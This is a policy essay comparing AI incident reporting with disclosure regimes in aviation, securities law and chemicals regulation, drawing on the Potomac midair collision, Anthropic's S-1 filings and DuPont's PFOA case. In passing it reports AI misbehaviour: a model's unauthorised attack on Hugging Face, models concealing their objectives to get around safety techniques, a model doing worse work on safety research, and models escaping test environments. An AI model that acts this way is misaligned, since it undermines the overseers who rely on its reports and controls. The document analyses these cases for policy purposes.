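| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 | Army |

The relevant reports were easy to miss because only about one in 1,900 of the controllers' mandatory reports concerned a close call with a helicopter. Radar was a much better source, but nobody routinely added up its records of close encounters. An automated FAA system flagged 874 risky-looking encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none as a near midair collision, according to NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

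One common measure of risk revealed little about the last part of the approach to Reagan National, where the collision happened. It counts how often a system on board airliners instructs pilots to climb or descend because another aircraft is too close. The system gives no such instructions below 900 feet during descent. The rate near Reagan National was 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, which made the airport look fairly safe.

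The information was also divided among people who could not see what the others had. PSA reviewed its own pilots' alerts but had no access to the FAA's radar analysis. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off alerts in airliners. One operator changed its procedures once it found out, which suggests that telling the people involved could have reduced the danger.

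Some controllers had recognised the problem without this analysis. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a group at the airport's tower proposed moving or removing the section of the route beside the runways. The FAA did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. They later asked the agency to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

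In its final findings, the NTSB put much of the responsibility on the FAA. Its statement of probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route close to the runway approach, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). The board also found that the FAA had the data and repeatedly missed the chance to act on it. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data and didn't know that its crews routinely flew above the route's altitude limits.

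The NTSB made 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). It asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved in one.

The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations. The FAA removed the dangerous section of the route within two months of the crash, but broader reforms required legislation, and the House and Senate passed different bills. In July 2026 the board was still pressing lawmakers to reconcile them (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). Negotiators agreed on a text in December (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). The bill, which is not yet law, would require better equipment for detecting nearby aircraft and have an expert panel evaluate how the FAA manages safety.

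### Does protection bring in more reports?

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and receives roughly 25 times as many now. That growth is consistent with protection encouraging reporting but doesn't prove it, because there are also more flights, people can file online, and airline programmes send their reports to NASA electronically. Annual reports also fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced the number of flights, although the protection had not changed.

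Denmark offers a better test. In 2001 it introduced confidential reporting without punishment for aviation staff, and reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Traffic growth is unlikely to explain such a large and sudden increase. However, the same reform made it an offence not to report, so we can't attribute the whole increase to protection. The European Commission's review of Regulation 376/2014 also found that reporting had increased, but noted difficulties in applying the protections.

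The Army's experience shows that people may not file reports even when they feel free to speak up. Investigators found that its helicopter crews in Washington generally felt free to raise concerns, yet the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision. Homendy cites research showing that, besides fearing the consequences, pilots don't report because it takes effort and they doubt that anything will change, which the tower controllers also had good reason to doubt.

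A fall in the number of reports is also hard to interpret. The US Air Force's transport and tanker crews filed 688 voluntary reports in fiscal year 2024 and were on course for about 543 in 2025, according to The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026). A programme for charter operators received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the drop may reflect seasonal effects, better safety or lower participation. Regulators can't tell these explanations apart without data that don't depend on people's willingness to report, such as radar data.

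### What protection can hide

The protections for individual pilots who file reports exclude crimes, accidents and deliberate violations, and a pilot cannot rely on them after a recent offence. These limits deal fairly well with critics' objection that protected reporting shields wrongdoing, but protecting companies is riskier.

In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, under a separate programme for companies, that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for several days before inspecting them. The programme required companies to stop a violation when they reported it, but an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. That would normally have protected the airline from a fine, but two FAA inspectors went to Congress, the case became public, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

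Confidentiality can also protect the regulator. Even the NTSB received only anonymous summaries of the voluntary reports about Reagan National, and it found that the FAA repeatedly failed to supply information it had promised investigators. If counts of close encounters at each airport had been public, someone outside the FAA might have questioned the helicopter route earlier. Publishing those counts would not have exposed any pilot or controller, since the most useful ones came from radar.

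Staff of the air traffic service appear to have needed protection. Some told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist would speak only after she had retired. She described mandatory reports that nobody had filed. Mandatory reporting therefore depends on protecting employees, because a company or agency can't report problems that its employees are afraid to write down.

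### How far AI resembles aviation

Aviation has workable definitions of an incident. The FAA counts a near midair collision if two aircraft come within 500 feet, or if a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The distance threshold is hard to evade, and crew reports cover dangerous cases that fall outside it. AI law has no equivalent. SB 53's definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the FRONTIER Act leaves "loss of control" undefined. A rule could cover any case in which a model enters an outside computer system without permission, whether or not it does damage, as well as any case that staff consider dangerous.

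AI also lacks a neutral investigator. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let them. California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but he is now suing OpenAI, so the company has good reason to volunteer as little as possible. An AI safety board on the NTSB's model could demand records but could not fine anyone. It could also criticise the regulator, and the NTSB's ability to do so proved essential after the Potomac collision.

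Airlines have a strong common interest in safety because a crash can frighten passengers away from flying altogether, and because competitors often operate the same aircraft. AI developers share this interest only in part. After a minor failure at one company, customers may move to another, which gives the first company a reason to keep quiet. A catastrophe, however, could bring strict rules or a public backlash against the whole industry. Developers also have training techniques and testing mistakes in common, so one company's incident can alert the others, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

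The protection that pilots get for reporting mistakes to NASA would not transfer easily to AI researchers. It gives pilots some protection from a regulator that could suspend their licences. AI researchers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so they would need protection like that in whistleblower laws. Leniency from the regulator would mainly benefit the companies, and the Southwest case suggests that it should depend on proof that the company has fixed the problem.

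AI developers have an advantage over airlines because they can record almost everything their models do and search it later. But Reagan National had plenty of records too. NASA has issued about one safety alert for every 280 reports it has received, and picking out the reports that warrant one takes experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. An AI reporting system would need people with comparable expertise, many of whom now work for the companies that would file the reports.

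## Finance: disclosing what investors would consider important

Aviation rules list most of the failures that companies must report. American securities law applies to businesses as different as banks and toymakers, and no list could cover everything that might go wrong at all of them. So the law combines many specific requirements with a general test called materiality. Roughly, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, can sue a company that misleads people about a material fact.

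Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement describing its business, finances, managers and main risks, and wait for the statement to take effect. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. SEC staff review these documents and can ask for changes, but the agency does not vouch for them. A notice on the cover page states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The SEC also cannot block an offering merely because the shares look like a bad investment. Its leverage is the power to delay a sale, much as the FDA's is the power to withhold approval of a drug.

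A listed company must publish annual and interim reports, and prompt notices of certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify the annual and interim reports, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false one can go to prison for up to 20 years. The two officers must also certify that the company has procedures for bringing important information to their attention, which gives them a reason to ask what its engineers know.

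Liability is strictest for the registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if it misstates a material fact or omits one that the law required, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. They cannot recover more than the public offering price of their shares. Anthropic's offering on 19 November raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, so its theoretical maximum liability is tens of thousands of times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Settlements are usually a small fraction of the maximum damages.

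### What counts as material

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC's shareholders had approved a sale to National Industries, which already owned 34% of the company, and one of them sued, saying the documents for the vote played down National's control. An appeals court had treated a fact as material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. The justices thought this too broad and required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. They feared that under a broader test, managers worried about liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

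In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to fraud in share trading. The company, Basic, was discussing a merger but publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks or knew of anything that would explain the trading in its shares. People who sold their shares after the first denial missed the $46 a share that the buyer eventually offered. Basic argued that talks become material only when the two sides agree on the price and structure of a deal. The court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A merger can end a small company's existence, so even one that will probably fall through may be important to investors.

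Most AI safety findings also concern events that may never happen. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion discovers a way for attackers to disable the safeguards on its main model. It estimates a 10% chance that an attack in the next year will force it to withdraw the model, which would cost shareholders $40 billion. The expected loss is $4 billion, or 2% of the company's value, and investors would probably want to know. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss falls to $400 million, or 0.2% of the company's value, and it is much less clear that they would. At a company worth $4 trillion, even the original $4 billion expected loss would be only 0.1% of its value.

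Courts do not apply a formula like this literally, and *Basic* left open how to treat speculative information other than merger talks. SEC staff have warned companies not to rely solely on a common rule of thumb that errors below 5% are immaterial. The larger difficulty is estimating the probability, because nobody has good statistics on how often a weakness in an AI model leads to disaster. Two honest engineers could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and a company that prefers not to disclose can use the lower one without lying.

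### When a company may stay silent

A company can sometimes lawfully keep even a material fact private. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a cap on sulphur in shipping fuel that would apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

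The investors who sued argued that an SEC rule on "known trends" had required Macquarie to discuss the cap. The court held unanimously that breaking such a rule was not enough for a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main anti-fraud rule. Investors can sue under it over a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because it leaves something out. They cannot sue under it over a "pure omission", where the company leaves out a fact but the omission doesn't make anything it said misleading. The SEC can still punish companies that break its disclosure rules, and Section 11 still covers omissions from a registration statement.

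In the earlier hypothetical, a developer's model gave dangerous help with a pathogen in four out of a hundred tests. The developer's shareholders probably could not sue under this rule if it had never discussed biological risk, but they might well have a case if it had told them that its safeguards reliably block such requests.

According to the SEC, Boeing told a half-truth of this kind after the first 737 MAX crash. The company had concluded internally that the MCAS software posed a continuing safety problem, yet it publicly described the aircraft as being as safe as any that had ever flown. In 2022, more than three years after the second crash, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings. The payment was meant for investors who had lost money.

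In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, fixed the bug and told investors in its next two interim reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could pursue the case, because warning them that something might happen can be misleading if it already has. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. AI developers could face similar claims if they describe loss of control as a future possibility when it has already occurred in their own tests or incidents.

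Opinions receive more protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis. A developer that writes "we believe the risk is low" could therefore be liable if it had not done the testing a reader would assume the belief was based on.

These rules could strengthen AI disclosure laws. SB 53 requires large developers to publish reports, so they cannot stay entirely silent about catastrophic risk. If a listed developer's report is misleading, its shareholders may be able to sue without waiting for California's Attorney General to act. The threat of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to write vaguely, because courts often find claims such as "safety is our priority" too general for any investor to rely on.

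### What compulsory disclosure achieves and costs

Researchers can measure some effects of securities disclosure because Congress and the markets extended it to new groups of companies on known dates. In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure duties of exchange-listed companies to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, meaning through dealers. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that between when the law was proposed and when it took effect, the most affected companies' shares returned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than those of listed companies that already had the duties, after adjusting for company size and other standard factors. The most affected companies' shares also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around when the companies announced that they had begun to comply.

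The likely explanation is that managers who had to report more found it harder to enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. But the study does not show how much of the gain came from better management and how much was a transfer from insiders to other shareholders. It also measured only benefits to investors, and a rule could raise share prices without helping people whom the company's products might injure.

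Bushee and Leuz (2005) studied a later extension, which from 1999 required companies to file reports with a regulator to keep their shares quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for small stocks. About three-quarters of the companies that had not previously filed left the board, mostly for a less regulated market. Shares in the companies that stayed and began filing became easier to trade. So did shares in companies that had been filing all along, perhaps because investors now trusted the whole market more.

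An AI developer could similarly avoid most securities disclosure by staying private. Anti-fraud rules still apply when a private company sells shares, but the company does not have to make public what it gives investors. A rule that applies only to companies listed on a stock exchange would therefore not cover some developers, however dangerous their models were.

Compulsory warnings also tend to become standardised. Since 2005 American companies have had to list their main risks in annual reports. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, and that reports became more repetitive, less specific and more reliant on stock phrases. New disclosure requirements, including the one on risks, explained much of the growth. Companies have little to lose by adding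 a warning, and it may protect them in court.

Specific warnings seem to be useful. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' risk factors the more often those risk factors mentioned particular names, places, dates and amounts. Changes in wording can be revealing too. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen found that companies that substantially rewrote their reports tended to have worse returns over the following months, and that changes to risk factors were especially informative. Investors apparently had not compared the new reports with the old ones. Readers of AI safety frameworks could easily make the same mistake, and a law could prevent it by requiring companies to mark every change.

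### The cyber-incident rule

In 2023 the SEC combined the materiality test with a short deadline. According to LexBlog, companies must publicly report a cyberattack within four business days of determining that it is material, and they must make that determination without unreasonable delay. The report has to cover the attack's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business, but it can omit technical details that would hamper the response. The Attorney General can approve a delay if publication would endanger national security or public safety.

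Many early reports described attacks that the companies did not consider material or had not yet assessed. Microsoft discovered on 12 January 2024 that state-backed hackers had read senior executives' emails, and reported a week later that the attack had not materially affected its operations. In March it updated the report to say that the hackers were using stolen information to try to get further into its systems. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed filings from the rule's first year and found that fewer than one in ten described a material impact. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to report immaterial attacks under a different heading, so that investors would not mistake them for serious ones.

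For AI developers, the SEC rule fills one gap in SB 53 and leaves another open. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, so a listed company would probably have to disclose their theft to the public within days of judging it material, even if nobody was hurt. But the rule defines an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and information, so it would not clearly cover a model that broke into another organisation's systems, even if the developer had lost control of it.

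The rule was still in place in spring 2026, but on 10 April five banking trade associations asked the SEC to repeal or narrow it, along with a requirement to describe how companies manage cyber risk, according to freewritings.law. One of the five, a group representing community banks, argues that detailed disclosures can give attackers a roadmap (ICBA, 2026). The associations had also complained in a 2025 petition that public reports conflict with the confidential ones companies give the government while an attack may still be under way.

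Criminals have already tried to exploit the rule. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it said it had hacked, had not reported the attack. The argument that disclosures give attackers a roadmap is less persuasive, because companies can leave out technical details and most filings are brief, though that brevity also limits what investors learn.

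### What banks report in confidence

Banks disclose much more to their supervisors than to investors. Examiners read internal records, interview managers and rate each bank from 1 to 5, and banks generally may not reveal the ratings. This is mainly because a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which might destroy a bank that could otherwise have recovered.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but had not forced it to correct them quickly. The warnings were confidential, so uninsured depositors and shareholders could not see them. As with the helicopter routes near Reagan National, officials had the information, but outsiders could not tell whether they used it.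 The argument for secrecy, that disclosure could start a run, is weaker for AI. Customers might abandon a developer after a bad test result, but their leaving would not make the model dangerous the way a run makes a bank insolvent.

Banks also file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury about transactions that may involve crime. A bank usually has to file within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts, and it may not tell the customer. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and wants lighter rules, published a survey of 19 institutions. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This figure understates the reports' value,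 because investigators can search the database without contacting a bank, but few people believe that officials read every report carefully.

Előd Takáts explained how high fines can make banks' reports less useful in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank knows more about its customers than the government does, so its choice of which transactions to report is useful information. If the fine for missing a crime is very high and an unnecessary report costs almost nothing, the bank will report anything remotely suspicious. In the extreme case it reports every transaction, and the government learns nothing from its judgement. Takáts suggested lower fines or a small fee for each report.

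The FRONTIER Act could create the same incentive, because it sets daily fines without defining "loss of control". A clearer definition would probably do more good than a higher fine. Regulators could also ask for a monthly count of minor incidents and require full reports only for serious ones.

### Anthropic's 2026 filings

Anthropic's registration statement was a test of how much a general duty to investors can reveal about AI safety. Between 26 October and 10 November, the company changed its account of whether AI was speeding up its own research. One threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Zinner (2026) compared the three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

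| Version | Has Anthropic met the threshold? | Would it notice an acceleration in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It had not designated any current model as exceeding it | Perhaps not until afterwards |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" it | It had failed to do so in the past |
| 10 November | Yes, on the basis of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress | Same as on 2 November |

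The middle version is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the last version, Anthropic also removed the sentence about current models. The shares began trading nine days later. The sentence might still have been accurate, because the company based its decision on future models, but it would have been a half-truth if Anthropic had kept it without disclosing its finding that it had met the threshold. Liability under Section 11 probably influenced the change, though Anthropic may have intended to disclose the finding anyway. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

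The reports that AI laws require might not have made this finding public. SB 53's transparency report accompanies a particular model. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Someone who read only the system card would have missed the company's broader conclusion. Under SB 53, that conclusion might have appeared in a confidential summary of internal use, but only if Anthropic considered it relevant to catastrophic risk.

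Investors received the conclusion but little of the evidence. Anthropic did not identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expected or give a date. It had also kept forecasts for future models out of METR's public assessment. Anthropic had good reason to avoid precise predictions, because the legal protection for listed companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

The filing's long safety warnings were part of 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that the company might therefore become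 less able to measure how well aligned they are (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is an important safety finding, but the warning leaves out how often the models concealed something and how Anthropic found out.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger considerably, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. This is partly because a risk factor has to explain how something could harm the investment. Anthropic therefore described a failure to develop safeguards fast enough as a possible cause of safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation that "could adversely affect our business".

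### Dangers that investors do not bear

Securities law protects investors, so a danger to other people counts as important only when it affects the company's value or the investment. It often does, because accidents bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. But in the largest disasters, the damage can exceed shareholders' losses, because they can lose only what they invested.

If a test implies a one-in-a-thousand chance that the $200 billion developer's model will cause $2 trillion of damage to other people, the expected damage is $2 billion. Shareholders can lose at most $200 billion, so their expected loss is no more than $200 million, or 0.1% of the company's value. If the possible damage were $20 trillion, the expected damage would be $20 billion, but the limit on shareholders' expected loss would stay the same. A company could reasonably conclude that the finding was immaterial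 in both cases. Insurance might not cover the difference, since Nolan reports that Anthropic itself warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Some investors would still care about dangers to the public. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose money if one of them damaged the entire economy, and some people buy shares in Anthropic because of its stated mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as shareholders' returns. Delaware law also requires it to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. But the duty to weigh those interests governs directors' decisions and does not make every danger to the public a material fact.

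Congress can require companies to disclose information for the sake of people other than investors. It did so for minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo, although a court struck down part of the resulting rule on free-speech grounds. The SEC has found it harder to broaden disclosure without Congress. In March 2024 it adopted a rule that would have made companies report climate risks and greenhouse gas emissions. It suspended the rule a month later during legal challenges, stopped defending it in 2025 and in May 2026 proposed repealing it, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). The SEC had justified the rule on the grounds that it would inform investors. A rule requiring AI developers to publish dangers that mostly threaten other people would be harder to justify that way.

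## Pesticides and chemicals: making competitors share safety studies

Laws on pesticides and industrial chemicals let a company that wants to sell a substance rely on safety studies that a competitor has already done, normally in return for paying part of the cost. Otherwise, every seller of the same weedkiller might have to repeat the same animal tests. Securities law can force a company to reveal a danger, but it gives rivals no right to use the research behind the warning. Drug and aviation rules mostly don't either, although makers of generic drugs can eventually rely on the original company's trials.

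### Relying on a rival's pesticide studies

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company generally can't sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. The company has to support its application with test results, but the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* lets it cite another company's tests instead of running its own.

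Suppose a company submits studies of a new active ingredient in 2010, and the EPA first registers the pesticide in 2012. Until 2022, ten years after registration, rivals normally need the company's written permission to rely on those studies. From then until 2025, fifteen years after submission, rivals can rely on them without permission if they offer to pay. After 2025, they can rely on them for free.

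If the two companies can't agree on a price within 90 days, either can ask for an arbitrator, whose decision is final unless there was fraud or other misconduct. The EPA does not delay the rival's registration during the dispute. An owner that refuses to take part in the arbitration loses its right to payment, and a rival that refuses loses its registration. The rival doesn't need a copy of the study because the EPA already has one.

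Congress introduced compensation in 1972 and left the EPA to settle disputes over the amount. The agency could not find a workable formula, and in 1977 one of its officials told Congress, "We frankly don't know how to do it." Congress gave the disputes to arbitrators the following year. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld most of the data-sharing scheme against a constitutional challenge in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) and did the same for the arbitration system in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985).

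The arbitrators have great freedom, as *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986) shows. PPG had relied on Stauffer's studies of butylate, a weedkiller. The arbitrators ordered PPG to pay half of Stauffer's direct testing costs ($1,465,000), plus 15 cents for every pound of butylate it sold from 1983 to 1992. On sales of two million pounds a year, the royalty would have totaled $3 million. PPG objected that the royalty charged it for getting to market sooner, when it should only have to contribute to the cost of the tests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the award stand because Congress had deliberately removed any standard for setting the price. A company in PPG's position therefore could not know in advance what it would pay to use a rival's data.

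### Splitting the bill in Europe

The EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to register substances that they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Under *Article 27* (REACH Online), a company registering a substance that others registered less than 12 years earlier must ask them for any data it needs from tests on vertebrate animals, and may ask for other data. Both sides must make "every effort" to share the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. If they cannot agree, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can let the newcomer refer to the data if the newcomer proves that it has paid a share of the cost. The earlier company can go to a national court if it thinks it is owed more.

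ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* gives an example in which seven companies share a study worth €210,000 that one of them owns. Each company bears €30,000, so the other six pay the owner €180,000 in total.

The sums change if company B owns an older, weaker study worth €140,000. B's study is worth a third less than A's, so B initially owes a third of a normal share, or €10,000. All seven companies then split the remaining €20,000 of B's share, which adds €2,857 to what each owes.

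| Company | Study it owns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Worth €210,000 | Receives €177,142 |
| B | Worth €140,000 | Pays €12,857 |
| C to G | None | Pay €32,857 each |

In ECHA's examples, a study's value is mainly what it would cost to carry out, with deductions for poor quality. One older study is valued at €20,000 less because the laboratory did not follow recognised quality rules and left out details such as the animals' age and sex. This method is more predictable than FIFRA's arbitration, but companies can still dispute every figure.

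In the first 25 REACH disputes that ECHA decided, common complaints included unexplained costs, unjustified annual price rises and prices that ignored how much of the substance a company sold, according to Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions*. In a dispute over a dye called Acid Orange 7, importers objected to an 8% annual surcharge and a further 15% on the value of each study. ECHA sided with the importers, and the data owner appealed, according to Burges Salmon's *What is fair in the context of data and cost sharing*. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) requires sharing agreements to list the cost of each item of data, which should make inflated costs easier to spot.

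Delay can help the data owner as much as a high price, because it keeps a competitor out of the market. ECHA lists all five decisions it issued between 28 August 2023 and 9 January 2024 as favourable to the company that complained, and three of them mention undue or unjustified delay. An earlier registrant can also ask to extend a competitor's waiting period by four months. FIFRA handles this better, because it lets the competitor start selling before the price for the data is settled.

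### Has sharing reduced duplicate testing?

Sharing has almost certainly prevented some duplicate tests, but the official figures do not show how many. Companies had registered 98% of substances jointly, according to ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2017), so most were at least using the same data file. Without sharing, however, some might have stopped selling the substance or found another way to fill the gap in their data, rather than running every test.

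The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. Much of this saving comes from an agreement under which countries accept safety tests done in one another's laboratories. The figure is good evidence that repeating tests is expensive, but it mostly concerns tests repeated for different countries rather than by competing companies.

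Duplication has been common. *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction* found 9,782 studies in the REACH records that tested substances on rabbits' eyes. They covered only 3,420 substances, or nearly three studies for each. But REACH may not have caused many of these repeats, because 53% of all the experimental studies in the database predate the regulation, according to the 2023 edition of ECHA's report.

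A shared study can also be flawed, and then every company that relies on it has the same problem. Companies often avoid testing a substance by using "read-across", inferring its effects from tests on a similar one. According to ECHA's 2023 report, the database now holds more animal data on long-term effects, mainly because officials demanded new tests where companies had not properly justified such shortcuts. *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* (2026), a summary of the agency's latest figures by the consultancy CIRS, reports that the justifications still often fail to meet the legal requirements.

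### What DuPont did not report

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main American law on industrial chemicals, requires companies to give safety studies to the government. Under section 8(d), in the U.S. Code's *Reporting and retention of information*, the EPA must write rules requiring companies to submit lists and copies of the health and safety studies they have carried out or know about, with no exception for unpublished studies. Section 8(e) requires a company to tell the EPA "immediately", even if nobody has been hurt, when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment.

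TSCA also limits secrecy by letting the EPA release health and safety studies of a chemical once it is on the market, even if the company considers them confidential. The EPA must still withhold details that would reveal how the company makes the chemical or the proportions of a mixture. In *The Trump EPA's latest TSCA gift to the chemical industry is illegal*, the Environmental Defense Fund accuses the agency of wrongly accepting confidentiality claims and publishing only company-written summaries of most studies in one risk evaluation. By contrast, Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that works for chemical companies, objects to the routine publication of full studies that cost their owners millions of dollars. A rival might use a published study, without paying for it, to register the same chemical in another country.

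DuPont ignored section 8(e) for about 20 years. It used PFOA, a chemical that stays in human blood for years, to make Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981, blood samples from pregnant workers showed that PFOA had passed from at least one of them to her fetus, according to EPA (2004). From 1987 DuPont also knew that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than its own safety guideline allowed. In 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont's reply left out the 1981 results. The agency learned of them in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action against DuPont, sent it documents he had obtained through the lawsuit.

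The EPA could in theory have sought a fine for each day DuPont failed to report, which came to $183.8 million for the 1981 data alone, according to the EPA's memo on the settlement. In 2005 DuPont settled all eight alleged violations for $16.5 million, including a $10.25 million civil fine, without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. It was still the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained.

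The memo explains why the agency accepted so much less. DuPont planned to argue that the human data merely confirmed what it had already reported from animal studies. The maximum penalty for the 1981 data would have fallen to about $6.1 million if a judge had agreed that the omission did not directly disrupt the EPA's work, or to $16.6 million if the judge had counted only the five years before the complaint. The EPA had also weakened its case over the tap water in the 1990s, when it offered companies a chance to audit their files and settle past failures to report. The offer was worded so unclearly that the EPA might have waived its right to punish DuPont's failure.

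Section 8(e) would still be a better model for AI than SB 53's incident rule, because evidence of a risk is enough to trigger it. The hypothetical developer whose model gave dangerous help with a pathogen in four out of a hundred tests would struggle to argue that this was not evidence of a substantial risk. It could, however, say, as DuPont did, that the result only confirmed what the regulator already knew. A list of studies like the one in section 8(d) would make such a result harder to hide, since officials could ask for any test on the list. But a company willing to withhold a finding might also leave the test off the list.

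### What AI developers could share

A toxicity study is useful to every company that sells the chemical because the molecule is the same whoever makes it. Impurities can differ, but a rat study of one company's butylate is still good evidence about another's. AI models differ in their training data, weights and safeguards. When OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research, it found essentially no such gap in its own older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A competitor could infer even less about its own models, so the finding would give it a reason to run the same test but could not replace that test. Relying on the finding alone would be like read-across, in which a company uses data on one chemical to predict the toxicity of another. Chemical companies struggle to justify read-across even when they know the exact structure of both molecules.

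However, several companies may build products on the same openly released model. One thorough test of that model would help all of them, at least until they retrained it or added their own safeguards.

Safety methods should transfer more easily than findings. Another developer could adapt the classifier that Anthropic uses to stop models from escaping a test environment, especially if it also received the training examples. But chemicals law offers little precedent for forcing Anthropic to hand these over. TSCA lets the EPA release what a company learned about a chemical's dangers, but keeps confidential how the company makes it. A technique for training a safer model is part of how a developer makes its product, so a law copied from TSCA would keep confidential the research that rivals could use most.

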